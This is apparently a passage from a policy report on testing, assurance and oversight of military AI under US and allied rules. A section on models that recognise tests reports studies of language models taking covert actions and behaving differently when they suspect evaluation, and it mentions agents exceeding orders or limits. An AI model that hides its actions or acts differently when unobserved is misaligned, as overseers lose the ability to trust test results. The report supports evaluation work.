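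This is too little scrutiny if the officer catches few of the model's errors. The matrix also leaves out how often the software is used. If both models are wrong 1% of the time, one that controls a gun firing ten times a year makes, on average, one mistake in ten years. A ranking model that nominates 1,000 targets a day causes five wrong strikes a day, even if officers catch half of its errors.

A strict reading of the categories would help. Category 3 covers information for critical decisions only where several independent safeguards exist, and a single hurried officer does not meet that requirement. Category 4 assumes that no one has to act to avoid an accident, but once officers routinely approve nominations, someone has to break the routine to prevent a wrong strike. If the software starts the attack and a person only monitors it, as the Pentagon's April doctrine foresees, category 4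 clearly does not apply.

Putting every advisory system in the top class could overload safety engineers with work on map displays and weather forecasts. A programme could instead plant errors in a model's output and put the model in the lower "influential" class only if officers catch nearly all of them.

The severity scale has a similar defect at the top, where it rates both one death and a nuclear war as catastrophic. A warning system that could start a war may therefore get the same index as the ship's gun, even though their acceptable failure rates differ greatly.

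### Testing and senior review under Directive 3000.09

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 adds rules for weapons to the general safety rules. Its testing requirements cover both autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous ones, which engage only targets an operator has selected. It requires "rigorous" verification and validation of both, as well as realistic tests against an enemy who adapts. If a weapon can't finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, it must break off or ask the operator for input. Testers must look for unexpected behaviour that emerges when parts interact, and check that engineers can quickly reprogram the AI on new data.

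These demands are sensible, but none sets a numerical threshold. Tests must give "sufficient confidence", and a reviewer decides how much that is. The directive tells the under secretary for research to oversee "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" but doesn't set any. The under secretary must also oversee "concrete, testable requirements for all non-AI elements" of a weapon, while the matching duty for the AI elements is to write testable requirements for the department's ethical principles. Testers must also confirm that the AI is robust "according to design requirements", so a contractor can make the test easier by writing a weaker requirement.

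Some autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials, once before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The under secretary for research joins them for the first review and the one for acquisition for the second. Before fielding, they must verify among other things that:

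- training and controls let operators exercise appropriate human judgment over the use of force
- tests have assessed reliability under realistic conditions, to a standard that reflects what a wrong attack could do
- engineers can correct unintended behaviour quickly
- someone is monitoring for changes in the environment, the data and the way troops use the weapon
- lawyers have reviewed the weapon

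The reliability standard follows the same logic as the inequality v > p × L, because the evidence must be stronger where a failure would do more harm. But officials could agree with this principle and still disagree about whether a 1% failure rate meets the standard.

Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review. Supervised autonomous weapons that protect crewed platforms or bases against sudden or massed attack, or that defend deployed drones and robotic vessels, are also exempt if they fire only at equipment. The last exemption covers autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment. The ship's gun is therefore exempt as long as someone supervises it, although MIL-STD-882E puts it in the most demanding class. There is a good reason for this, because a crew under missile attack may die if the gun has to wait for them.

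The operator of a semi-autonomous weapon may select a group of targets, but it has to be a particular group, such as one formation of tanks, and not a type of tank. If an officer orders drones to destroy every T-72 in a valley and the drones find the tanks themselves, the drones are autonomous weapons and need the review.

The deputy secretary of defense may waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". Human Rights Watch (2023) calls this a loophole, and in a war almost any new weapon could qualify. The waiver clause does not cover the testing requirements, but these are not in statute, so Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board seems able to waive them. AGORA's *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* reproduces a legislative provision that would require the Secretary of Defense to give notice of waivers under the directive. This would show how often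 officials grant waivers but wouldn't prevent them from doing so.

Nobody outside the department knows how demanding the review is in practice. According to Human Rights Watch, a spokesperson reportedly said in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed one. The department may have built nothing that required a review, or the exemptions may have covered everything it had built. The 2023 revision added a flowchart and a working group to help officials through the process but no major new limits on development, according to Breaking Defense.

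### What the directive leaves out

The directive does not apply to cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, mines, or systems that are not weapons. It therefore does not cover an agent that breaks into a neutral country's telephone network, however autonomous the agent is.

Decision support is the most important gap, and its boundaries are unclear. The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes software that cues targets to an operator or ranks targets already selected. If the ranking model is part of a missile launcher's fire-control system, the directive requires realistic testing. If the same model runs on a headquarters server and sends its list to the launcher by message, officials can say that it isn't a weapon system and that the directive doesn't apply, even though the officer and the target could be the same. The wider definition that Bondar and Mande of CSIS propose might close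 this gap. A smaller change that would also help is to apply the directive's testing rules to any program whose nominated targets officers routinely strike, without requiring three senior officials to review each program.

The revision that President Trump ordered, due on 3 September 2026, could have closed this gap. The department was still working on it when Tan wrote about it in late July, and by 2 December there was no public report that the department had issued it. The 2023 text is therefore probably still in force, unless the department has issued a new version without publishing it.

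Trump's instructions give few details about what will change. The White House wants the new directive to ensure "deliberate adoption" of AI that respects the chain of command, and it requires an annual review. That would be an improvement, since the directive's first two versions were more than ten years apart. But the order does not mention the senior review, the exemptions or the waiver, so the department could tighten or drop any of them.

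### Operational tests, security approval and legal review

The Pentagon's manual for testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems, DoD Manual 5000.101, dates from December 2024. It covers live-fire testing and operational testing, in which ordinary troops use a system under realistic conditions. Operational testing suits the ranking model well because testers can examine the officer and the software together. They could measure how many wrong nominations a tired staff lets through, which analysis of the software alone would not reveal.

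The manual applies to programmes that the operational test office oversees. Under Directive 3000.09, that office approves the test plans for major programmes and sets standards for testing later changes. Federal law also bars full production of a major weapon until it has completed initial operational testing. That rule is poorly suited to a language model that a command uses through a subscription, because the model has no production run. The office has had far fewer staff since Hegseth's cuts of 2025.

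Security authorization covers more AI systems than operational testing does, since almost any software needs it to run on a military network. It concerns three properties: confidentiality (outsiders can't read the data), integrity (nobody has tampered with it) and availability (the system works when people need it). A system can have all three and still produce wrong output. For example, the ranking model could list a school as a barracks even if only cleared staff see the list, nobody alters it and it arrives on time.

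In NSPM-11, the White House defines "AI security" in terms of confidentiality, integrity and availability and separates it from reliability, but the order does not maintain that distinction throughout. Its joint strategy for "AI risk management and assurance" is meant to protect those three properties and set "baseline AI security practices". Agencies could carry out the whole strategy and still have no method for checking whether a model picks the right building. The order's standard test methods could provide one, but they are to come partly through the director of the National Security Agency, and the public may never see them.

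The Pentagon's software instruction of September 2026 goes a little further. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that each part of the department must set risk requirements for each use of an AI capability, check before deployment that its performance benchmarks are sufficient, and keep monitoring them afterwards. This is much closer to assurance than a security approval, but the office that wants the capability also decides what counts as sufficient. Teams that use AI to write or test software must also record the models, versions and main datasets they used, according to MeriTalk. A similar record for models in command posts would at least show which version a set of test results belongs to.

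Lawyers review weapons separately. States that have joined the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions must determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined, but Pentagon policy requires its own legal reviews, and Directive 3000.09 applies them to modified weapons as well as new ones. Reviewers ask, for example, whether troops can aim the weapon at a particular military target. The answer is fairly obvious for a rifle, but for a learned model it depends on how often the model misidentifies civilians as soldiers where troops will use it. The legal review therefore can't be more reliable than the tests the lawyers receive.

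Hegseth's counter-drone memorandum of September 2026 shortens these reviews. It gives lawyers about ten days after they have the information they need, according to the St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, a copy of the Pentagon's release. That may be enough for a jammer like the last one, but it leaves no time to request more tests. ExecutiveGov reports that an official who rejects a request must also sign an explanation and send it to a task force. Neither account mentions a similar requirement for approvals, so rejecting a request takes more work.

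In the Pentagon's release, the memorandum bans repeat safety reviews of the same system, "configuration" and use case, which is more carefully worded than some summaries of the ban. If officials treat a retrained model as a new configuration, they can review it again. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that Hegseth issued a corrected copy in November, so the text has since changed in some way.

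### Britain, NATO and a comparison

Britain's Ministry of Defence issued Joint Service Publication (JSP) 936, on dependable AI, in November 2024. It covers AI throughout British defence, so a ranking model on a headquarters server falls under it whether or not it counts as a weapon. It puts five principles into practice: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, mitigation of bias and harm, and reliability. The main parts of the ministry must each appoint a senior officer who is accountable for responsible AI. Because the publication is internal policy, ministers could change it without asking Parliament.

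NATO adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. The alliance cannot force a member to follow them. They are mostly useful as a common vocabulary when one country's forces have to rely on another's software.

NATO's reliability principle is nearly the same as the Pentagon's. Both require AI to have explicit, well-defined uses and to be tested within those uses throughout its life. This is hard to apply to general-purpose models. Three million people can use GenAI.mil, and each decides what to type into it, so nobody has defined its uses in a way that testers could cover. Directive 3000.09 makes the Pentagon's principle a requirement for weapons, but KJZZ reported that the responsible-AI tenets for other projects are only a memo.

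| Rule | Scope | Evidence required | Who may waive it or accept the risk | Model updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIL-STD-882E | Hazards in defence systems, including software | Analysis and tests, depending on severity and control | Acquisition officials, more senior for higher risks | Hazard work continues through the system's life |
| Directive 3000.09 | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons | Verification, validation and realistic tests, with senior review for some | The deputy secretary, for the senior review | Tests after changes, and a new review if the algorithms or uses differ substantially |
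| DoD Manual 5000.101 | AI-enabled and autonomous systems that the test office oversees | Operational and live-fire tests | The test office decides what a plan must contain | The test office sets standards for retesting |
| Security authorization | Software on military networks | Protection of data and access | The authorizing official | Changes that affect security can reopen it |
| Legal weapon review | New and modified weapons | Legal analysis that draws on test results | No waiver in Directive 3000.09 | A modified weapon needs a review |
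| JSP 936 | AI in British defence | Evidence that each use meets the five principles | The ministry, as the policy's owner | Covers the whole life cycle |
| NATO principles | Members' military AI | Testing within stated uses | Each member decides for itself | Covers the whole life cycle |

### Why learned models fit badly

Verification compares a system with its specification, and a learned model has no complete specification. An engineer can specify how fast a gun must turn, but not what every rocket launcher looks like from every angle, in all weather and under every kind of netting. The training examples take the place of that description, so anything missing from them is also missing from the specification, and testers who take their images from the same collection will not notice the gap.

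The second obstacle is that a model's parameters are hard to read, and the third is that models change rapidly. Under Directive 3000.09, a weapon needs a new senior review when its algorithms "substantially differ" from the approved ones. A retrained model may have the same architecture, mission and targets as before, and an official in a hurry could call it the same system. But GPT-6.1 Astra was worse than its predecessor at staying within its limits, which a list of its components would not have shown.

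*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 240 documented testing practices and found eight assumptions behind them, all of which agents weaken. For instance, testers assume that they can divide a system's possible behaviour into regions and sample each, and that a system stays the same until somebody changes it. But an agent with a memory may act differently next week even if nobody has touched the software, and a rule that requires new tests after each update would not require a retest.

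An agent also works in long chains of steps. If each step is right 99% of the time and errors are independent, the agent completes a 20-step chain without error only 82% of the time. Errors are rarely independent, though, because the agent uses the result of one step as the input to the next. Evaluators therefore learn little about the agent's final plan by testing single answers.

Richard and colleagues conclude that a programme can meet every procedural requirement even if its test results don't support any claim about how the system will behave in the field. This is a serious criticism of the Agent Network project, which the Pentagon announced with a promise of "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight". It applies much less to a missile seeker, because the review excludes narrow rule-based systems and older kinds of machine learning.

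### Limits of use and runtime monitors

The simplest remedy is for developers to claim only that the ranking model works on snow-free daylight images of one region that are less than 30 days old, and to test it thoroughly within those limits. Richard and colleagues call such limits a bounded mission envelope. Stating the limits is useful only if something enforces them, because an officer who needs targets on a snowy day will be tempted to try the model anyway.

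A runtime monitor can do the enforcing. It is a small, separate program that checks each output of the model against fixed rules before anything happens. In the case of the ship's gun, it works like this:

1. The model classifies a radar track as a missile and asks to fire.
2. The monitor checks the track's speed, height and direction, and whether it lies inside a sector that the captain has opened for firing.
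3. If every check passes, the gun fires.
4. If one fails, the monitor blocks the shot and alerts the crew.

The monitor is ordinary code, so engineers can read and analyse it as MIL-STD-882E requires for software with an index of 1. They then have to show only that the monitor stops the mistakes that break a rule, not that the model never makes a mistake. Civil aviation already has a standard for this approach, ASTM F3269, which covers aircraft containing functions too complex to verify directly.

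Let m be the share of a model's harmful errors that break one of the monitor's rules, and c the share of the remaining errors that human reviewers catch. The failure rate p then falls to

p × (1 − m) × (1 − c).

Suppose the ranking model fails 1% of the time and reviewers catch 20% of its errors. Without a monitor, 0.8% of its nominations are harmful mistakes that reviewers miss. With a monitor that stops 60% of the errors, this falls to 0.32%, below the 0.5% break-even rate in the earlier example of a building nominated for a strike. The real gain would probably be smaller, because a monitor stops the obvious errors that reviewers are most likely to catch.

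Monitors work best where a rule can separate safe actions from dangerous ones. A monitor can easily block a shot outside a sector, at a target on a no-strike list, or based on a record that nobody has confirmed for a year. The last rule might have stopped the strike on the school in Minab, whose database entry was years out of date. But no short rule can establish whether a building is a barracks, which is why a learned model is used.

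The rules can also be wrong. In 2003, the Patriot's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were too broad, and engineers who verified that the software applied them correctly would have found no fault.

### Assurance cases and evidence that expires

An assurance case brings the different kinds of evidence together. It contains a claim about the system, the evidence for it, and an argument that connects the two. British defence has long required something similar, the safety case, for its equipment. For the ranking model, a case might run as follows:

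- Claim: in this province in summer, with images less than 30 days old, at most one nominated building in 200 is not a military target.
- Evidence: the model's results on buildings whose use investigators have confirmed.
- Argument: the tested buildings resemble those the model will see, the images come from the same satellites, and the enemy has not started to disguise them.

When these parts are written down, a critic can see which one to attack. For instance, if the investigators confirmed only the buildings they could reach easily, the argument fails even though the test results are correct. Richard and colleagues consider the argument the weakest part of the case for agents, because agents behave differently in the field than in tests.

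Assurance cases can also become a formality. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the people who wrote it had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway and missed the danger that destroyed it. An assurance case for a language model could fail in the same way, particularly if the model's supplier writes it and the Pentagon is in a hurry to accept it. The usual remedy is to have someone independent try to refute the argument, which takes time and skilled people.

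For agents in command and control, Richard and colleagues think that broad claims such as "the system is reliable" are out of reach, but that four narrower kinds of claim may be possible once the methods mature. The first two concern bounded mission envelopes and runtime constraints. The third is that the agent reached its answer in an acceptable way, which testers check by examining the whole sequence of steps. Testing only the final recommendation would miss, for example, an agent that recommended the right bridge after consulting a database it had no permission to open. The fourth is a measurement of how much the agent's behaviour varies across repeated runs of the same task. Sahoo's minimum scores for how far an agent obeys a correction would also fit into a case built on such claims.

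These proposals come from a review of published methods and interviews with experts, so they still need a trial on a real military agent. The review also does not assess whether people can supervise such agents, although most of the rules above depend on a human check.

Its most practical idea is that evidence should expire. Officials would state in advance what would invalidate a test result and name a person responsible for acting on it. For the ranking model, the approval might lapse when the supplier changes the model, when the first snow falls, when the enemy starts using decoys, or after 90 days regardless. The officer in charge would then have to repeat the tests or switch off the model. A commander mid-campaign will not want to do either, so the approval has to include the date from the start.

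## How much testing can establish

An approval that lapses after 90 days needs a new test to renew it, and somebody has to decide how long that test should be. The sample claim for the ranking model is that at most one nominated building in 200 is not a military target. Checking 50 buildings and finding no mistakes would be weak evidence for that claim, because a model that is wrong about one building in 50, four times the claimed maximum, would pass the same test more than a third of the time.

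### The zero-failure rule

If a model fails with probability p on each trial, it gets through n independent trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)^n. Testers want a model that is worse than the claim to pass by luck at most 5% of the time, so they set (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solve for n:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

To claim with 95% confidence that a system's failure rate is below some small value p, testers must run about 3/p independent, representative trials and see no failures.

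| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failure | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 947 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |
| 0.01% | about 30,000 | about 47,400 |

One failure raises the number of trials needed by nearly 60%, and a second raises it to about 6,300 when the target failure rate is 0.1%. Testers have to decide before they start how many failures they will allow, because extending the test each time the model fails gives a bad model extra chances to pass.

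*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains that the 95% means a clean run would have had at most a 5% chance of happening if the true failure rate were above the limit. It doesn't mean that the model is 95% likely to be good enough. To say that, an assessor must also state how likely a good model seemed before the test. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) showed that after a period without failures, someone with no prior opinion could conclude that there is an even chance of the first failure coming within another period of the same length. After 2,995 clean trials, such an assessor would give even odds on a failure in the next 2,995, which a command that nominates 1,000 targets a day would get through in three days.

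A test that requires 2,995 trials without a failure will reject many models that are better than a 0.1% claim requires. A model that fails 0.05% of the time, half the claimed rate, has only a 22% chance of passing. The test can also pass models that are not good enough. A model that fails exactly 0.1% of the time passes one test in 20, so a supplier that submits 14 such versions will more likely than not get at least one through.

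### Thirty days for one use of one version

Hegseth wants new models to be deployable within 30 days of release. Fitting 2,995 trials into that time means running about 100 a day. A computer can run 100 pictures through a model in minutes, but establishing the right answers is harder. If an analyst needs two hours to establish what a building was used for, checking 100 buildings a day will take 25 analysts working eight-hour days. In 1993 Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that tests of ordinary software, too, often take much longer than the operations they imitate, because testers must also judge whether each answer is correct.

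Simulation can supply thousands of cases with known answers. But in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini warn that when tests become easy to run, the doubt shifts to whether the test equipment and the supposedly correct answers can be trusted. For example, a simulated building is known to be a barracks because a programmer made it one, and it looks the way the programmer thinks a barracks looks.

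The 2,995 trials also cover only one use. A staff that wants the same model to rank buildings, identify vehicles and read intercepted messages needs a separate set of trials for each. For an agent, one trial is a whole task, such as planning a river crossing, and an expert may need a day to judge the plan. Few commands could supply 2,995 expert-days in a month. But 598 trials, or 20 a day, are enough to test the claim that the ranking model makes one mistake in 200, and a well-prepared test team could manage that within Hegseth's deadline.

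### What carries over to the next version

According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), tests support a claim about reliability only if testers ran them on the version of the software that the claim is about. This requirement makes sense even when an update is meant to be an improvement, because, as Littlewood and Strigini pointed out in 1993, there is no limit to how much worse a bad repair can make a program. They added that running the repaired program for a long time seems to be the only way to gain confidence in the repair. They were writing about programmers who change a few lines of code. Their argument applies even more strongly to retraining, which can change any of the billions of numbers in a model.

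Some test evidence may still count after conditions change. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, calculated how much for a self-driving car that moves from winter to summer driving with its software unchanged. They assume an assessor who starts out 80% confident that the car fails in fewer than one scenario in 10,000 in each season, and 90% confident that summer is no worse than winter. On those assumptions, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure can replace about 120 summer ones. If the car has also completed 200 summer scenarios without a failure, the winter record raises the assessor's confidence that it fails in fewer than one scenario in 1,000 from 84% to 90%. Further winter driving adds little, because it doesn't resolve the assessor's doubt about whether the seasons are comparable.

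Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software changes for future work. To handle them, their method would need a reason to believe that the new version is no worse than the old one, and a supplier's release note is weak evidence of that. GPT-6.1 Astra, for example, was no worse than its predecessor at finishing tasks but was worse at staying within limits.

A supplier's good record helps only a little. Littlewood and Strigini use a formula that gives the chance that a supplier's next version will meet the requirement as (n + 1)/(n + 2), if the last n versions all met it and the assessor knows nothing else. After ten good versions, the chance that the next one is bad is still 1 in 12.

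Test materials carry over to a new version of a model much better than test results do. Once analysts have established the real use of 3,000 buildings, they can test the next version on the same cases in an afternoon. But they must keep the cases secret from the supplier and replace some each time. Otherwise the supplier may train on them, which would raise the model's score without improving its performance in the field. Evidence about a runtime monitor also carries over if the monitor and its rules haven't changed. The share of errors that officers catch carries over only in part, because a new model's mistakes may look more convincing.

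A commander can also keep the old version. The evidence from testing it still applies for as long as the conditions of use stay the same and the supplier continues to support the model. War on the Rocks is right that constant change has made "test now, deploy forever" obsolete for generative models, but a critical system doesn't have to take every update.

### When targets are rare

When targets are rare, as in the earlier example of rocket launchers in a valley, even an accurate detector raises many false alarms. If one object in 100 is a target, a sample of 10,000 objects contains 100 targets. A detector that classifies 99% of targets and 99% of other objects correctly would flag 99 of those targets and wrongly flag 99 of the 9,900 other objects, so half of its alarms would be false.

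In general, if the detector's accuracy on both kinds of object is a, and a share b of all objects are targets, the share of alarms that are wrong is

(1 − a)(1 − b) / [(1 − a)(1 − b) + ab].

| Share of objects that are targets | Share of alarms that are wrong, at 99% accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1% |
| 1 in 10 | 8% |
| 1 in 100 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 91% |

The same detector can therefore be good enough to confirm targets that analysts already suspect, where perhaps half are real, but useless for searching a whole province. If testers use a set of pictures in which half show targets, they will find that 99% of alarms are correct. That figure is far too high for the province, where targets are much rarer.

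Rare targets also make the test much longer. If one object in 100 is a target, keeping wrong alarms down to one in 200 means the detector can falsely flag only about one non-target in 20,000. By the zero-failure rule, testers who use a convenient collection of objects and calculate the share of wrong alarms from the results would have to show the detector about 60,000 non-targets without a single false alarm. If they can test the nominations directly, drawn from the province in its real proportions, 598 nominated buildings are enough.

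### What more trials cannot fix

The zero-failure rule is valid only if the trials resemble future use, and an enemy can deliberately change the conditions of use. If a model has a weakness that affects one picture in 10,000, perhaps vehicles with a certain pattern of netting, there is a 74% chance that 2,995 random trials will miss it. Approval would then be reasonable only as long as that netting stayed rare. A red team that searches for such patterns is more useful than a larger random sample, but it can report only the weaknesses it finds.

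Conditions in war may also differ from those on the test range without anyone intending it. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a program's reliability can only be defined for a particular environment, and in 1993 they knew of no way to test a program in one environment and calculate how reliable it would be in another. An engineer can load a bridge to twice its expected weight and conclude that it will hold under normal traffic, but software has no comparable measure of stress. A rare combination of ordinary inputs can make it fail, so a model that works in thick smoke may still fail when it encounters an unfamiliar roof.

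Similar trials also provide less evidence than independent ones. Suppose testers use 3,000 video frames, taken from 100 scenes of 30 frames each. If the model always gets either a whole scene right or a whole scene wrong, the test amounts to only 100 independent trials. A result with no failures then rules out only failure rates above 3%, whereas 3,000 independent frames would rule out rates above 0.1%. Even a modest correlation of 0.1 between frames of the same scene makes the 3,000 frames worth about 770 independent ones, which raises the limit to roughly 0.4%. Testers who notice this problem can avoid it by collecting more scenes instead of more frames.

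Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, studied what an assessor can safely conclude when test results may not be independent. They found that assuming independence is sometimes harmless, but that in other cases a system that has run without failure deserves less confidence than one that has failed a few times. A flawless run may mean only that every trial repeated the same easy test, while scattered failures show that the trials varied. They also found that an assessor who starts with too little confidence in a system can't make up for it by testing, because good results will eventually lower that confidence.

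### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a missile seeker, a language model may well detect that it is being tested, because of invented place names, a suspiciously tidy scenario or the wording of a question. If it behaves differently as a result, the test doesn't measure how it would behave in real use.

In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, trained models not to take covert actions, in which a model hides what it is doing from the people it works for. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) reports that the training reduced covert actions but also made the models better at recognising their situation. Covert actions increased when the researchers suppressed the models' reasoning about being in a test, and decreased when they inserted such reasoning. Part of the apparent improvement may therefore have come from models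 behaving well because they suspected a test.

Newer models are better at telling tests from real work. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models a mixture of test transcripts and real conversations and asked which were which. A model's score is the chance that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing scores 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored highest in its family. The benchmark does not measure whether models recognise tests without being asked, or whether they behave differently when they do.

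Developers often check whether a model recognises tests by searching its written reasoning for remarks about being tested, but this method misses many cases. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from Britain's AI Security Institute for two versions of Claude. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.5 identified tests 12.5% of the time and Opus 4.6 45.5% of the time. But the share of cases in which the model mentioned a test without being asked fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. Anyone who counted only these unprompted remarks would have concluded that the newer model recognised fewer tests.

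An alternative is to look inside the model. Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to put a secret mark in its answer whenever it recognised a test, without mentioning the test in its reasoning. None of the three families of methods they tried for reading the model's internal activity could reliably predict the mark. Anthropic has had some success with another such method. According to Vishwarupe and colleagues, Anthropic found signs of test recognition in about 26% of the problems in a well-known programming test and in under 1% of real conversations.

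Recognising a test may not change a model's behaviour much. Donnelly and colleagues also cite a study in which adding or removing remarks about being tested had at most small effects on the answers of openly available models. Recognition can also make a model behave worse in a test, since a model that thinks it is in a simulation may take risks it would avoid in real use. But evaluators treat the problem as serious. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

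Vishwarupe and colleagues prove that an average score can't reveal a gap between behaviour in tests and behaviour in use, however many runs go into it. An agent that never exceeds its orders in an exercise but does so in one real mission in 20 will pass whether testers run 299 exercises or 30,000. To find the gap, testers have to compare behaviour in obvious tests with behaviour in what looks like ordinary work, for instance by slipping cases with known answers into a staff's daily queue. The problem mainly concerns alignment, because a model that mistakes a bus for a rocket launcher in fog will probably do so whether or not it detects that it is being tested.

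### Reliability that no test can show

Engineers faced a similar problem with airliner software in the early 1990s, when the usual requirement was fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini note that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure from a single system over 30 years.

Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test a system that may fail no more than once in a billion ten-hour missions. Testers would wait more than a million years, on average, to see one failure if they ran a single copy, and 114 years if they ran 10,000. Testing would still take too long if testers repaired faults as they appeared. Butler and Finelli assumed that each repair to six experimental programs would keep improving reliability at the rate seen so far, and found that exposing the last fault that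 mattered would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. Building several versions and combining their outputs by vote would help if the versions failed independently, but verifying independence at such low failure rates would require the same infeasible amount of testing.

Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion and showed that the returns from testing diminish long before reliability reaches extreme levels. In test data from a command and control system, a 3.6-fold increase in the average time between failures took almost 12 times as much total testing. The most frequent faults show up first, so each later fault takes longer to find, and fixing it improves reliability less.

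Butler and Finelli allow one exception. If a system receives an input only once a day, and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, they could complete the required testing in about 16 months. A target-ranking model resembles such a system more than it resembles a flight control system, because it handles separate cases that a computer can run quickly. Its testing is limited more by the supply of trustworthy cases than by time.

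### Whether critical uses must wait

Supporters of the assurance-first position can argue from these results that critical uses must wait, because nobody has the evidence yet. Defenders of speed can argue from the same results that if no test can prove a system safe, requiring proof would rule out ever deploying one. Both arguments depend on the failure rate that a given use can tolerate.

For the building nominated for a strike, the illustrative break-even rate was 0.5%, and it takes 598 trials without a failure to support a rate that low. That is weeks of work, so an official who skips it can't claim that proof is impossible. Littlewood and Strigini observe that military systems often have lower safety requirements than civil ones, because armies accept more risk from faults in return for protection against the enemy. A lower requirement takes fewer trials to test, which leaves less excuse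 for not testing. The result would still hold only for the conditions tested, and a model that can recognise tests would need other evidence as well.

For nuclear warning, the illustrative break-even error rate was one in a million, which would take about three million trials without an error to establish. Computers could simulate that many attacks and days without one, but testers have no real attack to check the simulations against. Defenders of speed are therefore right that demanding proof amounts to a permanent refusal, at least for any role in which the model's error alone could start a war. But the lack of proof is a good reason to refuse the model such a role rather than drop the demand.

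Designers can sometimes work around the limits of testing by making the system depend less on its software. In the early 1990s, British nuclear regulators would not accept any claim that safety-critical software failed less than once in 10,000 demands, however good the software seemed, so a plant that needed more protection had to get it from separate safeguards. Similarly, a ranking model can be allowed to fail more often if a monitor and attentive reviewers check its list than if the list goes straight to a launcher.

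If supporters of the assurance-first position refuse to set a numerical standard, their position becomes a demand never to deploy, because a critic can always ask for one more test. A zero-failure test has some of the same effect, because it rejects most models whose failure rate is half the permitted maximum. A fairer rule would allow a few failures in a longer test. With 4,742 trials and one permitted failure, a model that fails 0.05% of the time passes about 31% of the time instead of 22%, and longer tests that permit more failures raise its chances further.

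Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 2011 that the limit on what anyone can show about software depends on the system and the available evidence, and that readers had wrongly credited them with a fixed limit. Where the evidence falls short of the requirement, they see three honest choices: deploy with limited confidence, don't deploy, or openly set a lower requirement, at least at first. They regard lowering the requirement as a social and political decision about acceptable risk, which nobody should present as a technical finding. Hegseth's acceptance of imperfect alignment could be such a decision, but he gave no acceptable failure rate for any use, so testers have no requirement to test against.

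## Who can check or stop a deployment

Hegseth has set no acceptable failure rate, but other people could insist on evidence before an unproven system goes into use. Auditors can report what evidence is missing, testers can supply it, companies can refuse to sell, Congress can pass laws or withhold money, and a commander can decline to use a system. Several of them raised objections in 2025 and 2026, but few had the power to delay a deployment.

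### The auditors' report

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (published 14 October 2026) examines how the Pentagon supervises its AI projects. GAO surveyed ten parts of the department, including the Army, the Navy, Special Operations Command and Cyber Command, about one project each. The projects included automatic target recognition and AI agents. According to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), the survey ran from 12 June to 14 August 2025.

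| Answer | Projects out of ten |
|---|---|
| The team had identified risks in operational use | 6 |
| The team had identified no such risks | 4 |
| Requirements were not aligned with the responsible-AI tenets | 4 |
| Someone would continuously monitor the system after deployment | 7 |
| The official did not know whether anyone would | 3 |

That six teams had identified risks is a better sign than it may seem, because any program that picks out targets carries some risk, and these teams had at least looked for it. The other four may have harmless projects or may not have looked very hard, and the survey can't show which.

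The four projects whose requirements didn't match the tenets are a clearer problem. A contractor builds to the requirements, and testers check the result against them. If the requirements omit monitoring, a system can pass all its tests without it.

GAO cautioned that these numbers can't be generalized to the whole department. Officials knew of 378 AI projects in February 2026 and thought the true total was higher. Even if GAO had chosen its ten projects at random, three out of ten would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Some projects were also at an early stage, when an official might reasonably not know who will monitor them. The survey ended almost five months before Hegseth's January memorandum, so the memorandum can't have caused the gaps officials described.

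The department's plan for responsible AI was also behind schedule. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that 29 of the 64 tasks in the 2022 plan were incomplete in April 2026. The council that coordinates this work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025 because its organisers were busy with other matters, such as guidance on generative AI. Officials in four parts of the department told GAO that collaboration could have eased problems they had during the gap.

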